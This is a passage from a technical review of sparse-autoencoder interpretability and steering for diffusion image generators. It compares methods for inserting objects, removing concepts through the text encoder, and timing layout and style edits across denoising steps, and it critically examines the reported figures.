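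Painting is a better practical reason to use a dictionary. Once someone has found the feature for ears, they can add ears to any picture. Activation steering would instead need activations from images with and without ears, and a new set for every other concept.

### Finding a feature for a named object

The dictionary helps only if one can find the right feature, and looking through 5,120 of them is slow. Baker tested ways to find a set of features from a name, using the down.2.1 autoencoder that Surkov and colleagues published. Baker then used the features to insert 20 types of object, including sandwiches, bears and horses, into unrelated pictures.

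ESSI generates images of the object, outlines it with a segmentation model, and scores each feature by its share of the activation inside the outline, minus its share inside the outlines of other objects. This is nearly the RIEBench formula, but it uses other objects instead of a paired image. ESSI then keeps the fewest features, at most 64, that let a simple classifier tell the object's patches from the background with at least 95 per cent of the accuracy it reaches with all the features.

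To insert a sandwich into a picture of bears, Baker added the sandwich features inside the outline of the bears, each at a multiple of its average activation. Baker scored the edits with the Editing Precision Ratio, which He and colleagues had used for faces. Here the ratio is the change in an image classifier's score for the sandwich, divided by the average change in its scores for the 19 other objects. Baker selected the features with five methods, and each column below uses a different way to set their strength.

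| How the features were chosen | Strength set by a classifier | Strength set by a search on removal |
|---|---|---|
| ESSI | 1.99 | 2.64 |
| Adaptive thresholding | 2.48 | 2.52 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 1.86 | 1.88 |
| SAeUron | 2.59 | 2.48 |
| CASL (at down.2.1) | 0.54 | 0.51 |

Adaptive thresholding and optimal sparse probing come from earlier work on finding small sets of informative units. SAeUron is a method for removing concepts. With the first four methods in the table, the intended object's score changed roughly 1.9 to 2.6 times as much as the other objects' scores. The ratio counts changes in either direction and doesn't measure their size, so it doesn't show that a recognisable sandwich appeared. The test used 19 edited pictures per object and a single random seed, so the differences among these four methods are too small to rank them confidently.

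CASL, He and colleagues' method, performed poorly here. Baker attributes this to the move from faces in a 50-step model to varied objects in SDXL Turbo, and found no settings that made it work well.

The methods differ mainly in how much computation they need. ESSI needed about 28 trillion arithmetic operations per concept, while SAeUron needed 250 quadrillion, roughly 9,000 times as many. SAeUron generates images for every combination of settings it tries, while ESSI generates none during its search.

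In Baker's preliminary tests, features from down.2.1 also worked better than those from the other blocks, even though few of the features selected on RIEBench came from that block. These findings are compatible because adding a sandwich to a picture of bears requires a feature that can add a whole object, while RIEBench's paired images already share a layout.

Baker questions whether sparse autoencoders are necessary. The experiments assume that they are the best way to represent features, but activations may be less polysemantic than researchers believe. The comparison doesn't test whether autoencoders are necessary, because all five methods use the autoencoder.

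### Steering the text encoder

Other researchers train the sparse autoencoder on the text encoder instead of the image network, and change the prompt's vectors before passing them on. A U-Net feeds these same vectors to every cross-attention layer at every denoising step, so one change reaches all the blocks.

Kim and Ghadiyaram (2025), in *Concept Steerers*, give two reasons for this choice. Users can name the concept they want in words, and many image generators share the same few text encoders, so one autoencoder can serve several of them. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, they trained on activations from the tenth of the text encoder's 12 layers. The steering formula is

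$$x_{\text{steered}} = x + W_{\text{dec}}\big(\lambda\,\text{ENC}(x_C)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the encoded prompt, $x_C$ is the encoded name of the concept, such as "minimalist", and ENC is the autoencoder's encoder. A positive $\lambda$ adds the concept and a negative one removes it.

This method adds all the features that the concept's name activates, rather than switching individual features on and off. Kim and Ghadiyaram drop the TopK rule at this stage because they found that it discards information needed for good images, so every feature with a positive score is included. The result is close to adding the concept's encoding, minus a constant offset and the autoencoder's error.

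They tested whether the autoencoder matters by adding the plain encoding instead, either uncorrected or corrected for only the offset or only the error. They found that all three variants removed nudity less reliably or damaged the images, but they support this only with example pictures and give no scores. Their test of dictionary size also leaves some doubt about how much the individual features matter. With dictionaries of 3,072 to 49,152 features, the share of images with nudity varied only between 0.36 and 0.53 per cent, without a clear trend.

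Their main results are on that task. The table shows the share of images in which a detector found nudity, first for I2P, a set of 4,703 real user prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, and then averaged over four sets of prompts written to defeat safety measures. FID measures image quality and the CLIP score measures fit to the prompt, both on ordinary captions.

| Method | I2P (%) | Adversarial prompts (%) | FID (lower is better) | CLIP score (higher is better) |
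|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, unchanged | 17.8 | 87.05 | 16.71 | 31.3 |
| MACE (retrains the model) | 1.51 | 1.68 | 16.80 | 28.7 |
| TraSCE (acts during generation) | 0.45 | 5.75 | 17.41 | 29.9 |
| Concept Steerers | 0.36 | 4.28 | 18.67 | 30.8 |

Kim and Ghadiyaram describe their method as the most robust on average, but MACE has a lower figure for adversarial prompts. Their method leads TraSCE by about four images on I2P, but it takes 3.16 seconds per image, compared with 15.62 for TraSCE and 3.02 for the unchanged model. In a study with 22 volunteers, participants preferred the steered and unsteered versions of ordinary images equally often.

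Violence was harder to remove than nudity. On adversarial prompts for violent content, 43.7 per cent of the steered images still counted as violent, even with the best layer. Violence may correspond less well than nudity to a single direction in the text encoder, since it covers blood, weapons and fights.

The same approach can change a style or an attribute. In example images, Kim and Ghadiyaram zoomed out from a dog to show its whole body and turned a car blue. They also report that edits at high strengths can alter objects, for example by changing the style of a bench in a winter scene, and suggest letting users choose a region for the edit. Painting features inside the U-Net already lets users do this.

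Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, steered individual features of the text encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They trained the autoencoder on the encoder's second-to-last layer and kept only the features that fired on nouns, adjectives and adverbs, about a tenth of the total. To label a feature, they generated four images with and without it and asked a vision-language model for keywords describing the difference, which produced labels such as "elderly", "neon" and "desert". Like Surkov and colleagues, they steered both inputs to guidance, moving the prompt's vectors towards the feature and the negative prompt's vectors away from it.

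The researchers then measured the CLIP similarity between images and prompts for 100 pairs of a prompt and an attribute. The unsteered images scored 0.264 with their prompts. The steered images scored 0.216 with the same prompts and 0.228 after the researchers added the attribute's name to the text. They take the statistically significant rise from 0.216 to 0.228 as evidence that the steering worked.

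Steering lowered the fit to the original prompt by 0.048, four times the gain from adding the attribute's name. The steered images acquire some of the attribute but lose more of what the user asked for. There is also no control that scores the same steered images with an unrelated attribute name, so some of the gain could come from adding a word of any kind.

They found Stable Diffusion 3.5 substantially harder to steer. That model combines three text encoders, and many features of the autoencoder they trained on the combined output had no clear meaning. Sharing an autoencoder between generators is therefore harder for models that combine several text encoders.

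Text-encoder edits offer no direct control over where in the picture the change happens. *SAEdit* (2025) partly addresses this by applying a direction to a single word's vector. In a picture of a woman and a child, for instance, the user can make only one of them laugh and adjust how strongly. Because this method selects objects by name, it can't edit anything the prompt doesn't mention, such as a tree the model added to the background. A painted mask in the U-Net can select such objects by their position in the image.

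## When during denoising features can change composition or style

SDXL Turbo generates an image in one to four denoising steps, so the timing of an edit hardly matters. Stable Diffusion 1.4 takes about 50 steps, and adding a feature at step 3 may have quite a different effect from adding it at step 30. Tinaz and colleagues tested this with their separate autoencoders for the first, middle and last steps. They conclude that the model determines layout first and style next, and that only fine texture can still change near the end. The evidence that layout comes first is good. It is less clear that style is determined only in the middle steps, and an experiment without autoencoders suggests that it may be determined earlier.

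### Reading the layout at the first step

To turn feature activations into a predicted layout, Tinaz and colleagues used their concept dictionary, the table that lists object names for each feature. For one noun in the prompt, such as "tree", the procedure is as follows:

1. At each cell of the grid, find the most active features at the chosen step.
2. Look up the object names listed for those features and combine their word embeddings into one vector for the cell.
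3. Measure how similar each cell's vector is to the embedding of "tree".
4. Mark the cells whose similarity is above a fixed threshold.

The marked cells form the predicted mask. The researchers compared it with the outline that their vision models drew around the trees in the finished image, using the same overlap measure as for labelling features. They ran the test on 5,000 new prompts and skipped nouns that had no word embedding or that the vision models didn't detect in the image.

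At the first step, the bottleneck's features predicted the final positions with an average overlap of about 0.26. For a test prompt asking for several men walking on dirt with palm trees in the background, the features already indicate roughly where the men, the dirt and the trees will be, while the model's own estimate of the finished image shows nothing recognisable. The estimate is a blur because, when the input is pure noise, the estimate with the smallest expected error is close to an average of the many images the noise could have come from. The activations inside the network can still differ between regions.

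The layout must in principle be predictable at this point. The researchers used the DDIM sampler, which in its standard form adds no fresh noise during denoising, so the starting noise and the prompt determine the final image. Interestingly, a single pass through the network already computes some of the result, and a lookup table is enough to read it.

An overlap of 0.26 is low, though. If the predicted mask and the real outline are the same size, about 41 per cent of each lies inside the other. The score is also hard to judge because the researchers give no baseline. If an object covers 16 of the 64 cells in the bottleneck's grid, marking 16 cells at random would typically score about 0.14, but marking the whole grid would score 0.25. A rule that ignores the activations could come close to the reported score if most of the objects in the test are large. The masks in the published examples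 separate the objects from one another, which suggests that they do better than such a rule, but a baseline would show whether they do across the whole test.

The unprompted pass is a partial check, because its activations at the first step can't contain anything about men or palm trees. Tinaz and colleagues could still extract a coarse layout from its features, though consistently less accurately than from the prompted pass. Some of the accuracy must therefore come from the noise itself or from common patterns in pictures, such as sky at the top and grass at the bottom. The difference in accuracy between the two passes is a better measure of how far the model has already placed the things the prompt names.

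Accuracy levels off by the middle step, which the researchers take to mean that the layout is mostly final. They also note that their reference outlines limit the score, because the predicted masks at late steps are often more accurate than the outlines. For the noun "church", the mask from the last step leaves out the doors and windows, probably because the features there have more specific labels. The overlap measure counts this as an error if the reference outline includes the doors. The coarse grid at the bottleneck also limits how well any mask can fit a thin object. The plateau is consistent with a layout that has stopped changing, but it could hide some further refinement.

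Recordings from only three steps can't show when the layout settles between the first step and the 25th. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (Yeung, Poduval and colleagues, 2026) compared bottleneck activations across all 50 steps of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which has the same U-Net design. It found a short early phase of roughly 10 to 15 steps, then a much longer phase in which the activations differ mainly in scale. This suggests that the layout settles closer to step 15 than to step 25, although similar activations are only indirect evidence about layout.

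### Edits at three stages

To test whether the features control the layout as well as predict it, Tinaz and colleagues edited the bottleneck's update during one stage of denoising at a time. The early stage covers the first 40 per cent of the process (about 20 steps), the middle stage the next 40 per cent (about 20 steps) and the final stage the last 20 per cent (about 10 steps).

One test tries to confine an object, such as a bee, a book or a dog, to one quadrant of the picture. The researchers collected the set $C$ of all features whose list of names includes the object and changed the update at each position as follows:

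$$\Delta D'_{ij} = \begin{cases} \Delta D_{ij} + \beta\,\|Z_{ij}\| \sum_{c \in C} f_c & \text{inside the quadrant} \\ \Delta D_{ij} - \sum_{c \in C} f_c & \text{outside it} \end{cases}$$

Here $\|Z_{ij}\|$ is the length of the vector of all feature activations at that position. It scales the edit to the position, because a fixed strength worked better for some objects than for others.

The researchers describe this as setting the object's features to a chosen value inside the quadrant and to zero outside it. But outside the quadrant, the printed formula subtracts each feature's vector only once, which would reduce an activation of 15 to 14. If the experiments followed this formula, the objects moved mainly because the features were strengthened inside the quadrant.

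The other test tries to change the style of the whole picture by adding one feature at every position:

$$\Delta D'_{ij} = \Delta D_{ij} + \beta\,\frac{\|Z_{ij}\|}{\sum_{i,j}\|Z_{ij}\|}\, f$$

The researchers chose three features from the middle step's dictionary: 1722 for a cartoon look, 524 for beaches with sea and sand, and 2137 for paintings. For the first and last steps, they used the features whose lists of names had word embeddings most similar to those of the chosen three.

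They then measured both kinds of edit on larger samples. For position, they extended the list to ten objects and used a segmentation model to locate the object's centre in each edited image. They counted an edit as successful if the centre lay in the intended quadrant, which happens a quarter of the time by chance. For style, they edited images from 1,000 prompts and computed each image's CLIP similarity to the words on the feature's list. They counted an edit as successful if the similarity rose at all.

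| Measure | Early | Middle | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object in the chosen quadrant (chance: 0.25) | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| Style edits that raised the CLIP similarity | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| Average rise in CLIP similarity | 0.007 | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| LPIPS distance from the unedited image (style edits) | 0.653 | 0.385 | 0.114 |

(The text of the paper gives the early and final success rates for style the other way round. The figures here follow its detailed table.)

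### How firmly the layout settles

At the early stage, the edits moved objects to the chosen quadrant in 80 per cent of cases, and in the examples other things in the picture, such as a flower, stayed as they were. In the middle stage the success rate fell to 35 per cent, which the researchers regard as comparable to chance. These edits distorted the images but didn't change their layout. In one example, an edit meant to put a book in the top left quadrant turned a tea cup there into a book, but the large book that filled most of the scene didn't move. By the final stage the edits changed only small details.

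Part of this decline may come from the settings. The researchers used a strength of 4,000 at the early stage, 400 in the middle and 1,000 at the end, so the middle-stage edit was ten times weaker relative to the activations than the early one. A stronger edit might have moved more objects, though the distortions at 400 suggest it would have damaged the images first. The researchers varied the strength systematically for style but show no such comparison for position. The final stage also has half as many steps as the others, which gives an edit less time to take effect.

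Taken literally, the formula at the early strength adds a vector thousands of times longer than the feature activations at that cell. An edit of that size shows that the layout can still be changed at the early stage, but not that the features determine the layout at their usual activations.

Tinaz and colleagues offer two reasons why they needed such strong interventions, both involving information that bypasses the edit. One is the unprompted pass of classifier-free guidance. This explanation is unlikely given the guidance arithmetic in the tiger-texture example, because leaving the unprompted pass unedited should make the edit stronger.

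The skip connections, which bypass the bottleneck, are a better explanation, and they also affect how to interpret the failures at later stages. By the middle of denoising, the input already contains a partly formed picture, and the skip connections can pass on its outlines whatever happens at the bottleneck. These failures therefore show that editing the bottleneck can no longer move objects, but editing other blocks, or several blocks at once, might still do so. The researchers suggest repeating the work on diffusion transformers, which would avoid this problem.

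### Whether style waits until the middle

Style edits worked best in the middle stage, where they raised the CLIP similarity in 93 per cent of images, and the average increase was three times as large as at the other stages. In the examples, the pictures took on a cartoon look or a sandy texture while the objects stayed in place. At the early stage, the same features, or their nearest matches, changed the pictures far more. However, they mostly rearranged the pictures without giving them the style.

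The success rate makes the other stages look more effective than they were. An edit that changed images at random would raise the similarity in roughly half of them, so the 58 per cent for the beach feature at the early stage is close to no effect. At the final stage the rate was 78 per cent, but the average rise in similarity was only 0.006. The words on a feature's list name objects, so the score measures similarity to those objects as much as to a style.

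The choice of features is a greater problem. The researchers chose the middle-step features partly by looking at the images that activate them, but matched features at the other steps by word similarity alone. This favours the middle stage, and an early style edit may have failed because it used the wrong feature. Word matching is also least reliable at the first step, because the features' lists of names are most alike there.

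The cartoon match may be sound, since the matched feature is number 1722 in all three dictionaries. A concept would have the same number in two unrelated dictionaries of 5,120 features only about once in 5,120 times, so the autoencoders probably started training from the same random weights and this feature kept its number. The caption to the strength comparison also associates feature 1722 with a cartoon look at every step. The beach and painting features have different numbers at each step (2366 and 2929 at the first, 2349 and 3593 at the last), so their matches are more doubtful.

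| Feature | Rise in CLIP similarity, early | Middle | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartoon | 0.010 | 0.019 | 0.007 |
| Beach | 0.003 | 0.028 | 0.004 |
| Painting | 0.009 | 0.015 | 0.005 |

The cartoon feature also had the largest rise at the early stage, as expected if poor matches explain part of the failure. But it gained only about half as much there as in the middle, and it changed the image far more, with an LPIPS distance of 0.647 compared with 0.379. At the early stage, varying the feature's strength changed the arrangement of the image but never produced a consistent cartoon look. In the middle, a higher strength produced a more pronounced cartoon look. The difference between the stages is therefore probably real for this one style at the bottleneck.

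### Switching the prompt instead of a feature

Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, studied timing without using features, which avoids the matching problem. They start generating from a prompt such as "a realistic photo of a person", switch to "a realistic photo of an old person" at a chosen step, and let the model finish. A vision-language model judges whether the image shows an old person. Repeating this with different switching times and random seeds shows how late a concept can enter. They tested about 800 combinations of concept and setting on five models: Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5, PixArt-alpha and FLUX.1 dev.

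In all five models, style, colour, weather, season and time of day had to enter earliest. Age and gender could enter around the middle, and accessories later still. In SDXL, switching to a prompt with an accessory still worked half the time with 41 per cent of the process left. These results support the idea that global properties settle before local ones. However, style was among the first to settle here, whereas Tinaz and colleagues could change it best in the middle.

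Two differences between the experiments could explain this. First, a feature edit can push the activations well beyond their usual range, so it can change the picture more than a prompt can. By the middle stage, the half-finished picture may already look like a photograph, and the word "cartoon" in the prompt can't override that, although a strong feature edit can. Second, the experiments used different standards for success. A cartoonish texture on a photograph would raise the CLIP similarity a little, but a judge asked whether the picture is a cartoon might still answer no. The middle-stage edits may thus have added the surface texture of a style to a picture whose overall look was already set.

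The early feature edits also stopped after 40 per cent of denoising, while a switched prompt stays in place until the end. Any early push towards cartoons could therefore have faded as the model continued with its ordinary prompt. Continuing the feature edit to the last step would show whether this happened.

The deadline for changing the layout also depends on the setting and the model. Sammani and colleagues found that unusual combinations, such as a horse in a living room, had to be introduced earlier than common ones, such as a cat in a living room, so a test of ten objects in everyday prompts can't establish a general deadline. Tinaz and colleagues expect similar behaviour in other architectures because they attribute the learned concepts mainly to the denoising objective. The order of the prompt results was indeed stable across models, but Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1 dev, which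 learn straight paths from noise to image, fixed most concepts earlier than the others.

Switching prompts earlier in denoising makes an edit more likely to appear but preserves less of the original image. Sammani and colleagues measured this trade-off by switching at the points where a concept enters 30, 50, 60, 70 or 90 per cent of the time. At the 30 per cent point, the edited images had a CLIP similarity of 0.93 to the originals, but the change often didn't appear. At the 90 per cent point, which comes earlier in denoising, the similarity was 0.77. They recommend switching between the 50 and 70 per cent points.

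### Sliding windows on SDXL

Surkov and colleagues ran a test that separates when an edit starts from how long it lasts. They used SDXL with 25 steps and features from their SDXL Turbo autoencoders. In one series, the edit starts at step 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20 and continues to the end. In the other, it lasts only five steps, and the window moves from steps 0–5 to steps 20–25. They painted features for ears, beards, fur, tiger texture and giraffe pattern onto parts of a pirate and a cat, and applied features they describe as "evil" and "cartoon" to the whole picture.

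Editing features throughout denoising changed the images a great deal, while starting later preserved more of the original, the same trade-off as with prompts. Features of the style block, up.0.1, began to take effect later than features of the composition block, down.2.1.

This agrees with the order that Tinaz and colleagues propose. It comes from a different model and doesn't depend on matching features between steps, because each edit uses the same feature throughout. But the evidence is example images without scores, so it doesn't show how many steps later the style block's features start to work. An edit's strength could also affect when it seems to start working, since a weak edit needs more steps to become visible.

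The comparison also changes both the block and the kind of feature. The tiger texture feature in up.0.1 may work late because it represents a texture or because of its block. The dictionary for down.2.1 also contains features that look like styles, such as feature 4998 for cartoon characters. If such a feature worked at the same steps as the object features in down.2.1, the timing would depend on the block rather than the kind of feature. The researchers tested a cartoon feature but don't report this comparison. Lei and Yao's measurements on SDXL suggest that the block matters at least in part, because down.2.1 generally contributed less to a concept's activation as denoising went on, while up.0.1 contributed more.

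### The same order within a single step

Zhang and colleagues found in 2023 that a diffusion model forms the layout in the early steps, then the content, and finally material and style. When SDXL Turbo produces an image in one step, it can't spread these stages over time. Surkov and colleagues, who cite this finding, suggest that SDXL Turbo goes through the same order across its blocks. The blocks run in the order down.2.1, up.0.0, up.0.1, and the effects of removing them follow a similar sequence, from composition through local detail to colour and texture.

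The parallel is plausible, but it doesn't show that distillation moved the process from the steps into the blocks. SDXL Turbo was distilled from SDXL, which, according to the style-transfer work on that model, already has a layout block and a style block and runs them in the same order at every step. The order across blocks may therefore have existed before distillation, alongside the order across steps. If distillation did compress the steps into the blocks, SDXL Turbo's blocks should be more specialised than SDXL's are during its first step. Removing the same blocks from both models during the first step only would test this.

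## Building one set of features for all denoising steps, and the contrast with language models

Tinaz and colleagues used a separate dictionary for each denoising step, so they had to match features between steps by the words in the features' labels. With one dictionary for all steps, a researcher could follow a single feature from the first step to the last. Several groups have built such dictionaries, which can reconstruct activations at every step. The dictionaries differ in how clearly they show when something enters the image, and none has clearly improved editing.

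### What repeated passes change

A language model that writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time computes each token's activations once per layer and keeps them, whereas an image generator processes the same positions again at every step. With 50 steps and two guidance passes per step, Stable Diffusion 1.4 produces 100 activation vectors for each position at each block. In SDXL, a 1024 × 1024 image has a 32 × 32 grid at the blocks studied here, so the prompted passes alone produce 51,200 vectors per block over 50 steps, compared with 1,000 vectors per layer for a language model processing a 1,000-token text.

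Many of the image vectors are nearly identical. Yeung and colleagues found that, in the bottleneck of Stable Diffusion 1.5, assuming an activation stays the same for ten steps explains 57 per cent of its variation. Neighbouring cells in a patch of sky also have almost the same activations, whereas those of neighbouring words usually differ.

At the same time, *TIDE* (Huang, Zhuo and colleagues, 2025) points out that the distribution of activations differs a great deal between noisy and nearly clean inputs. An autoencoder for an image generator therefore has to handle vectors that are too similar in some ways and too different in others.

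### Reusing a dictionary from one step

Surkov and colleagues took the simplest approach, training on SDXL Turbo's single step and applying the autoencoders unchanged to four-step SDXL Turbo and 20-step SDXL. For the autoencoders with $k = 160$ and 5,120 features, explained variance stayed high at every step when measured on 100 generated images. The researchers later used the four-step setting for RIEBench.

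A plausible reason is that a one-step model produces the whole picture in a single pass, so its activations must cover both layout and texture, while SDXL spreads that work over many steps. The shared origin of the two networks probably helps too.

High explained variance at $k = 160$, however, is weak evidence that the features carry over. An autoencoder that combines 160 of 5,120 directions can approximate many vectors of length 1,280, even some for which its features have no clear meaning. The sliding-window edits described earlier are better evidence, because features from the $k = 10$ dictionary kept their meaning on SDXL. But those edits are selected examples, so they don't show how many of the 5,120 features carry over.

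### Why neighbouring steps overlap and distant steps don't

Surkov and colleagues also measured how much the active features change during generation by computing the cosine similarity between the feature activations at each step and those at the previous step. The similarity rose quickly and stayed high for most of the process.

That seems to conflict with a measurement Lei and Yao made with their shared dictionary for SDXL. They picked the five features that best represented a concept at each step and compared them with the five from the first step. In down.2.1, the average overlap fell from 0.746 to 0.485 during denoising, and it also fell in the other three blocks. If overlap means the share of the five features that match, about half of a concept's top five features from the first step are no longer in its top five by the end.

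The results are compatible because small changes add up. A cosine similarity of 0.98 between neighbouring steps means that the list of activations has turned by about 11 degrees. If it kept turning in the same direction, after about eight steps it would be at right angles to its starting point and share no active features with it. A 20-step process has 19 such changes, so comparing only neighbouring steps can't show whether the list stays close to its starting point or moves far from it.

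Real activations probably don't drift that steadily. Yeung and colleagues found that the activations settle into a stable pattern after a short early phase. Huang and colleagues saw abrupt changes in a diffusion transformer's sparse features at the step where contours form. Most of the turnover therefore seems to happen early, which fits the rapid rise in overlap that Surkov and colleagues saw.

A single dictionary can still describe every step well even if different features are active at each one. But a feature that represents "horse" at the first step may not represent the horse at the last.

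### Separate dictionaries and a pooled one

Tinaz and colleagues trained separate autoencoders for each step, which lets each one fit the activations at its own noise level. They used 18 autoencoders for three steps, so covering all 50 steps the same way would take 300.

SAeUron, a method for removing concepts that Cywiński and Deja published in 2025, uses a pooled dictionary instead. According to Lei and Yao, it gathers one block's activations from all denoising steps and trains a single autoencoder on them without telling it which step a vector came from. With $h_{t,i}$ for the activation at step $t$ and position $i$, the reconstruction part of such a loss is

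$$\sum_t \sum_i \|h_{t,i} - h'_{t,i}\|_2^2$$

The autoencoder has only one offset, $b_{\text{pre}}$, for all steps. Suppose every activation at the late steps contains a constant (5, 0, 0, 0) that has nothing to do with the picture. The offset can't suit both the early and the late steps, so a feature may have to fire at every late position to write this constant. In the toy example with $k = 3$, that feature would take one of the three places needed for fur, red and shadow.

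Steps with large activations also contribute more to the loss, since their errors are larger. When Yeung and colleagues built a pooled dictionary for comparison, they first rescaled each step's activations to remove this imbalance.

### Telling the autoencoder which step it is

Huang and colleagues gave the autoencoder the step as an extra input. Their model is PixArt-α, a diffusion transformer with 28 layers, and they trained one autoencoder per layer. Before encoding, their method adjusts each activation vector $x$ with a scale and a shift that depend on the step:

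$$x_{\text{mod}} = x \cdot (1 + \text{scale}) + \text{shift}$$

In the example above, a shift of (−5, 0, 0, 0) at the late steps would remove the constant and free the wasted place. If the late activations were twice as large as the early ones, a scale of −0.5 would make them comparable. PixArt-α already adjusts its activations this way at each step, and the researchers started from its trained values.

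Huang and colleagues took 80,000 pairs of real images and captions, added noise to each image and recorded the network's activations on the result. The U-Net studies instead recorded activations during generation.

The researchers trained autoencoders with and without information about the denoising step to test whether it helps. They also tried keeping only a random sixteenth of the positions from each image, to reduce repetition between neighbouring positions. The figures are averages over the 28 layers. Lower error and higher cosine similarity mean better reconstruction.

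| Positions used | Step given | Error, training data | Error, new data | Cosine similarity, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | no | 0.0033 | 0.0123 | 0.935 |
| all | yes | 0.0031 | 0.0102 | 0.944 |
| one sixteenth | no | 0.0025 | 0.0126 | 0.962 |
| one sixteenth | yes | 0.0025 | 0.0102 | 0.964 |

Giving the autoencoder the denoising step reduced the error on new data by 17 to 19 per cent. It barely changed the cosine similarity, which improved far more when the researchers dropped most of the positions. Huang and colleagues call the gains slight but also report much faster training. Their abstract gives an error of 0.001 and a cosine similarity of 0.97. These figures are closer to the results on the training data than to those on new data, where the error is ten times as large.

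These autoencoders are also much less sparse than the ones for SDXL Turbo. They have 73,728 features, 16 times the length of the activation vector, and a sparsity setting of 5 per cent. If that means 5 per cent of the features are active for each vector, about 3,700 features represent a vector of 4,608 numbers. Good reconstruction would then be unsurprising, and the list of active features would be far too long for anyone to read.

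The training loss also contains a term that penalises differences between neighbouring steps:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{temporal}} = \lambda\,\|F_t - F_{t+1}\|_2^2$$

$F_t$ appears to stand for the feature activations at step $t$. If a feature stays active for many steps, this penalty could be part of the reason, along with the generator. The abrupt change at the contour stage is more convincing because it appeared even though the penalty discouraged such changes.

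### One code for the whole trajectory

The designs so far compute a new list of feature activations at every step. Yeung and colleagues instead wanted one list to cover a position's entire history, so that a feature could stand for a development over time, such as grass that appears at the second recorded step and stays. They recorded the activations of Stable Diffusion 1.5's bottleneck during the prompted pass at six of the 50 steps, then joined the six vectors of 1,280 numbers at each position into a trajectory of 7,680 numbers.

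An ordinary autoencoder could train directly on these trajectories. But most of what is present at one step was already there at the step before, so the features would mainly describe content that persists, and few would show when something new appeared. The researchers therefore removed the predictable part first. With $a_i$ for the rescaled activation at recorded step $i$, they fitted a linear prediction from the previous step and kept only the error:

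$$r_i = a_i - (W_i\, a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

Their method, ReSAE, trains on the first activation followed by these unpredicted changes, $[a_0, r_1, \dots, r_5]$.

The toy features show what this does. Suppose the cell contains fur at three recorded steps, and red appears at the third. The activations are (9, 12, 0, 0), (9, 12, 0, 0) and (9, 18, 8, 0). If the prediction is simply that nothing changes, the autoencoder receives (9, 12, 0, 0), (0, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 6, 8, 0). Fur now appears only at the first step and red only at the third. To turn a learned feature back into activations, the method carries it forward with the same predictions. If $u_i$ is what the feature adds at step $i$, its feature vector there is

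$$\phi_i = W_i\,\phi_{i-1} + u_i$$

So fur, which adds something only at the first step, still gets a feature vector at all three.

No information is lost in this conversion, since adding the predictions back recovers the original activations. What changes is how the loss counts errors. If $\hat a$ is the reconstructed trajectory, ReSAE minimises

$$(a - \hat a)^\top M\,(a - \hat a), \qquad M = L^\top \Sigma^{-2} L$$

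where $L$ subtracts the predictions and $\Sigma$ contains the scale of each entry. On the plain trajectory, an autoencoder that misses the fur pays for the mistake at all three steps. Under $M$ it pays once, when the fur arrives, because the later steps follow from the first.

The prediction step has a separate matrix for each of the 64 positions and each of the five changes, about 524 million numbers in total, or nine times as many as the autoencoder. It explains 67 per cent of the variation at the later steps, compared with 57 per cent for assuming no change.

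ReSAE was trained on 50,000 images and has 3,840 features, of which 50 are active on average per trajectory. It explained 31 per cent of the variation in the unpredicted changes, compared with 18 per cent for an autoencoder trained on the plain trajectory. For the activations themselves, ReSAE explained 47 per cent and the other autoencoder 58 per cent.

ReSAE's features were also more concentrated in time than the plain version's. On the main measure, 64 per cent of ReSAE's features had at least three fifths of their unpredicted change in a single interval, against 4 per cent for the plain version. That measure favours ReSAE because it uses the same linear predictions as the training. When Yeung and colleagues instead compared each feature vector with the one before, the figures were 59 and 37 per cent, so ReSAE's advantage remained but was much smaller.

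### Finding the moment when the prompt changed

To test the features against a known event, Yeung and colleagues switched the prompt during generation, as Sammani and colleagues had done. They took 290 pairs of prompts from RIEBench, such as a cat and a tiger, and switched from one to the other at step 9, 19, 29 or 39. They then compared the feature activations with those of an unswitched image and trained a classifier to predict when the switch had happened, a task where guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

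This is a hard test for the late switches because they barely change the image. At step 39, 90% of the edited regions had an LPIPS distance of 0.04 or less from the original.

Yeung and colleagues ran the test on four designs with roughly equal numbers of active features. They trained one autoencoder per design themselves, so the rival autoencoders are their own versions. The table also gives the gain in CLIP similarity from editing images with each dictionary, at a fixed LPIPS distance of 0.25 from the original.

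| Design | Variance explained, activations | Variance explained, unpredicted changes | Switch found, all features | Switch found, five features | Editing gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReSAE | 47% | 31% | 45% | 40% | 0.34 |
| One code for the plain trajectory | 58% | 18% | 31% | 33% | 0.33 |
| Separate dictionaries for the unpredicted changes | 44% | 33% | 63% | 42% | 0.37 |
| One pooled dictionary | 53% | 20% | 35% | 32% | 0.20 |

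Separate dictionaries for each step located the switch best when the classifier saw all the features. This is almost guaranteed, because each feature belongs to one step, so the features that changed reveal the step. With only the five most informative features, separate dictionaries did as well as ReSAE. ReSAE's advantage is that its features span all the steps, so a researcher can follow one feature across steps without matching features between dictionaries.

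Without a classifier, the researchers also estimated when the prompt was switched by checking when the five most-changed features usually act. This method was correct in 60 per cent of cases for ReSAE. For the plain trajectory it was correct in 25 per cent, no better than guessing, because it placed nearly every switch in the first interval. As a control, they used the second prompt from the beginning, and the method correctly identified the first interval for ReSAE in 260 of 290 cases.

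ReSAE's lead over the plain trajectory depends on dictionary size. ReSAE has 3,840 features, half the number of values in a trajectory, while most sparse autoencoders have several times more features than inputs. With 15,360 features, the classifier's accuracy was 35 per cent for ReSAE and 33 per cent for the plain version, a difference within the margin of error. When the classifier used five features, ReSAE still led by seven points.

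Knowing when a feature acts also doesn't reveal what it means. A classifier given the five features could barely identify what kind of edit the switch had made, and Yeung and colleagues leave open what the features mean and what causal role they play.

The editing results mostly don't distinguish the designs. The margins of error were about 0.15 in either direction, and ReSAE was reliably better only than the pooled dictionary. Separate dictionaries trained on the plain activations had the highest gain, 0.39. A dictionary trained on the first step and reused at all the others, following Surkov and colleagues, gave 0.25. Adding the average difference between the two images' activations, without a dictionary, gave 0.32. That last result agrees with the RIEBench results on SDXL Turbo, where plain activation steering also did well.

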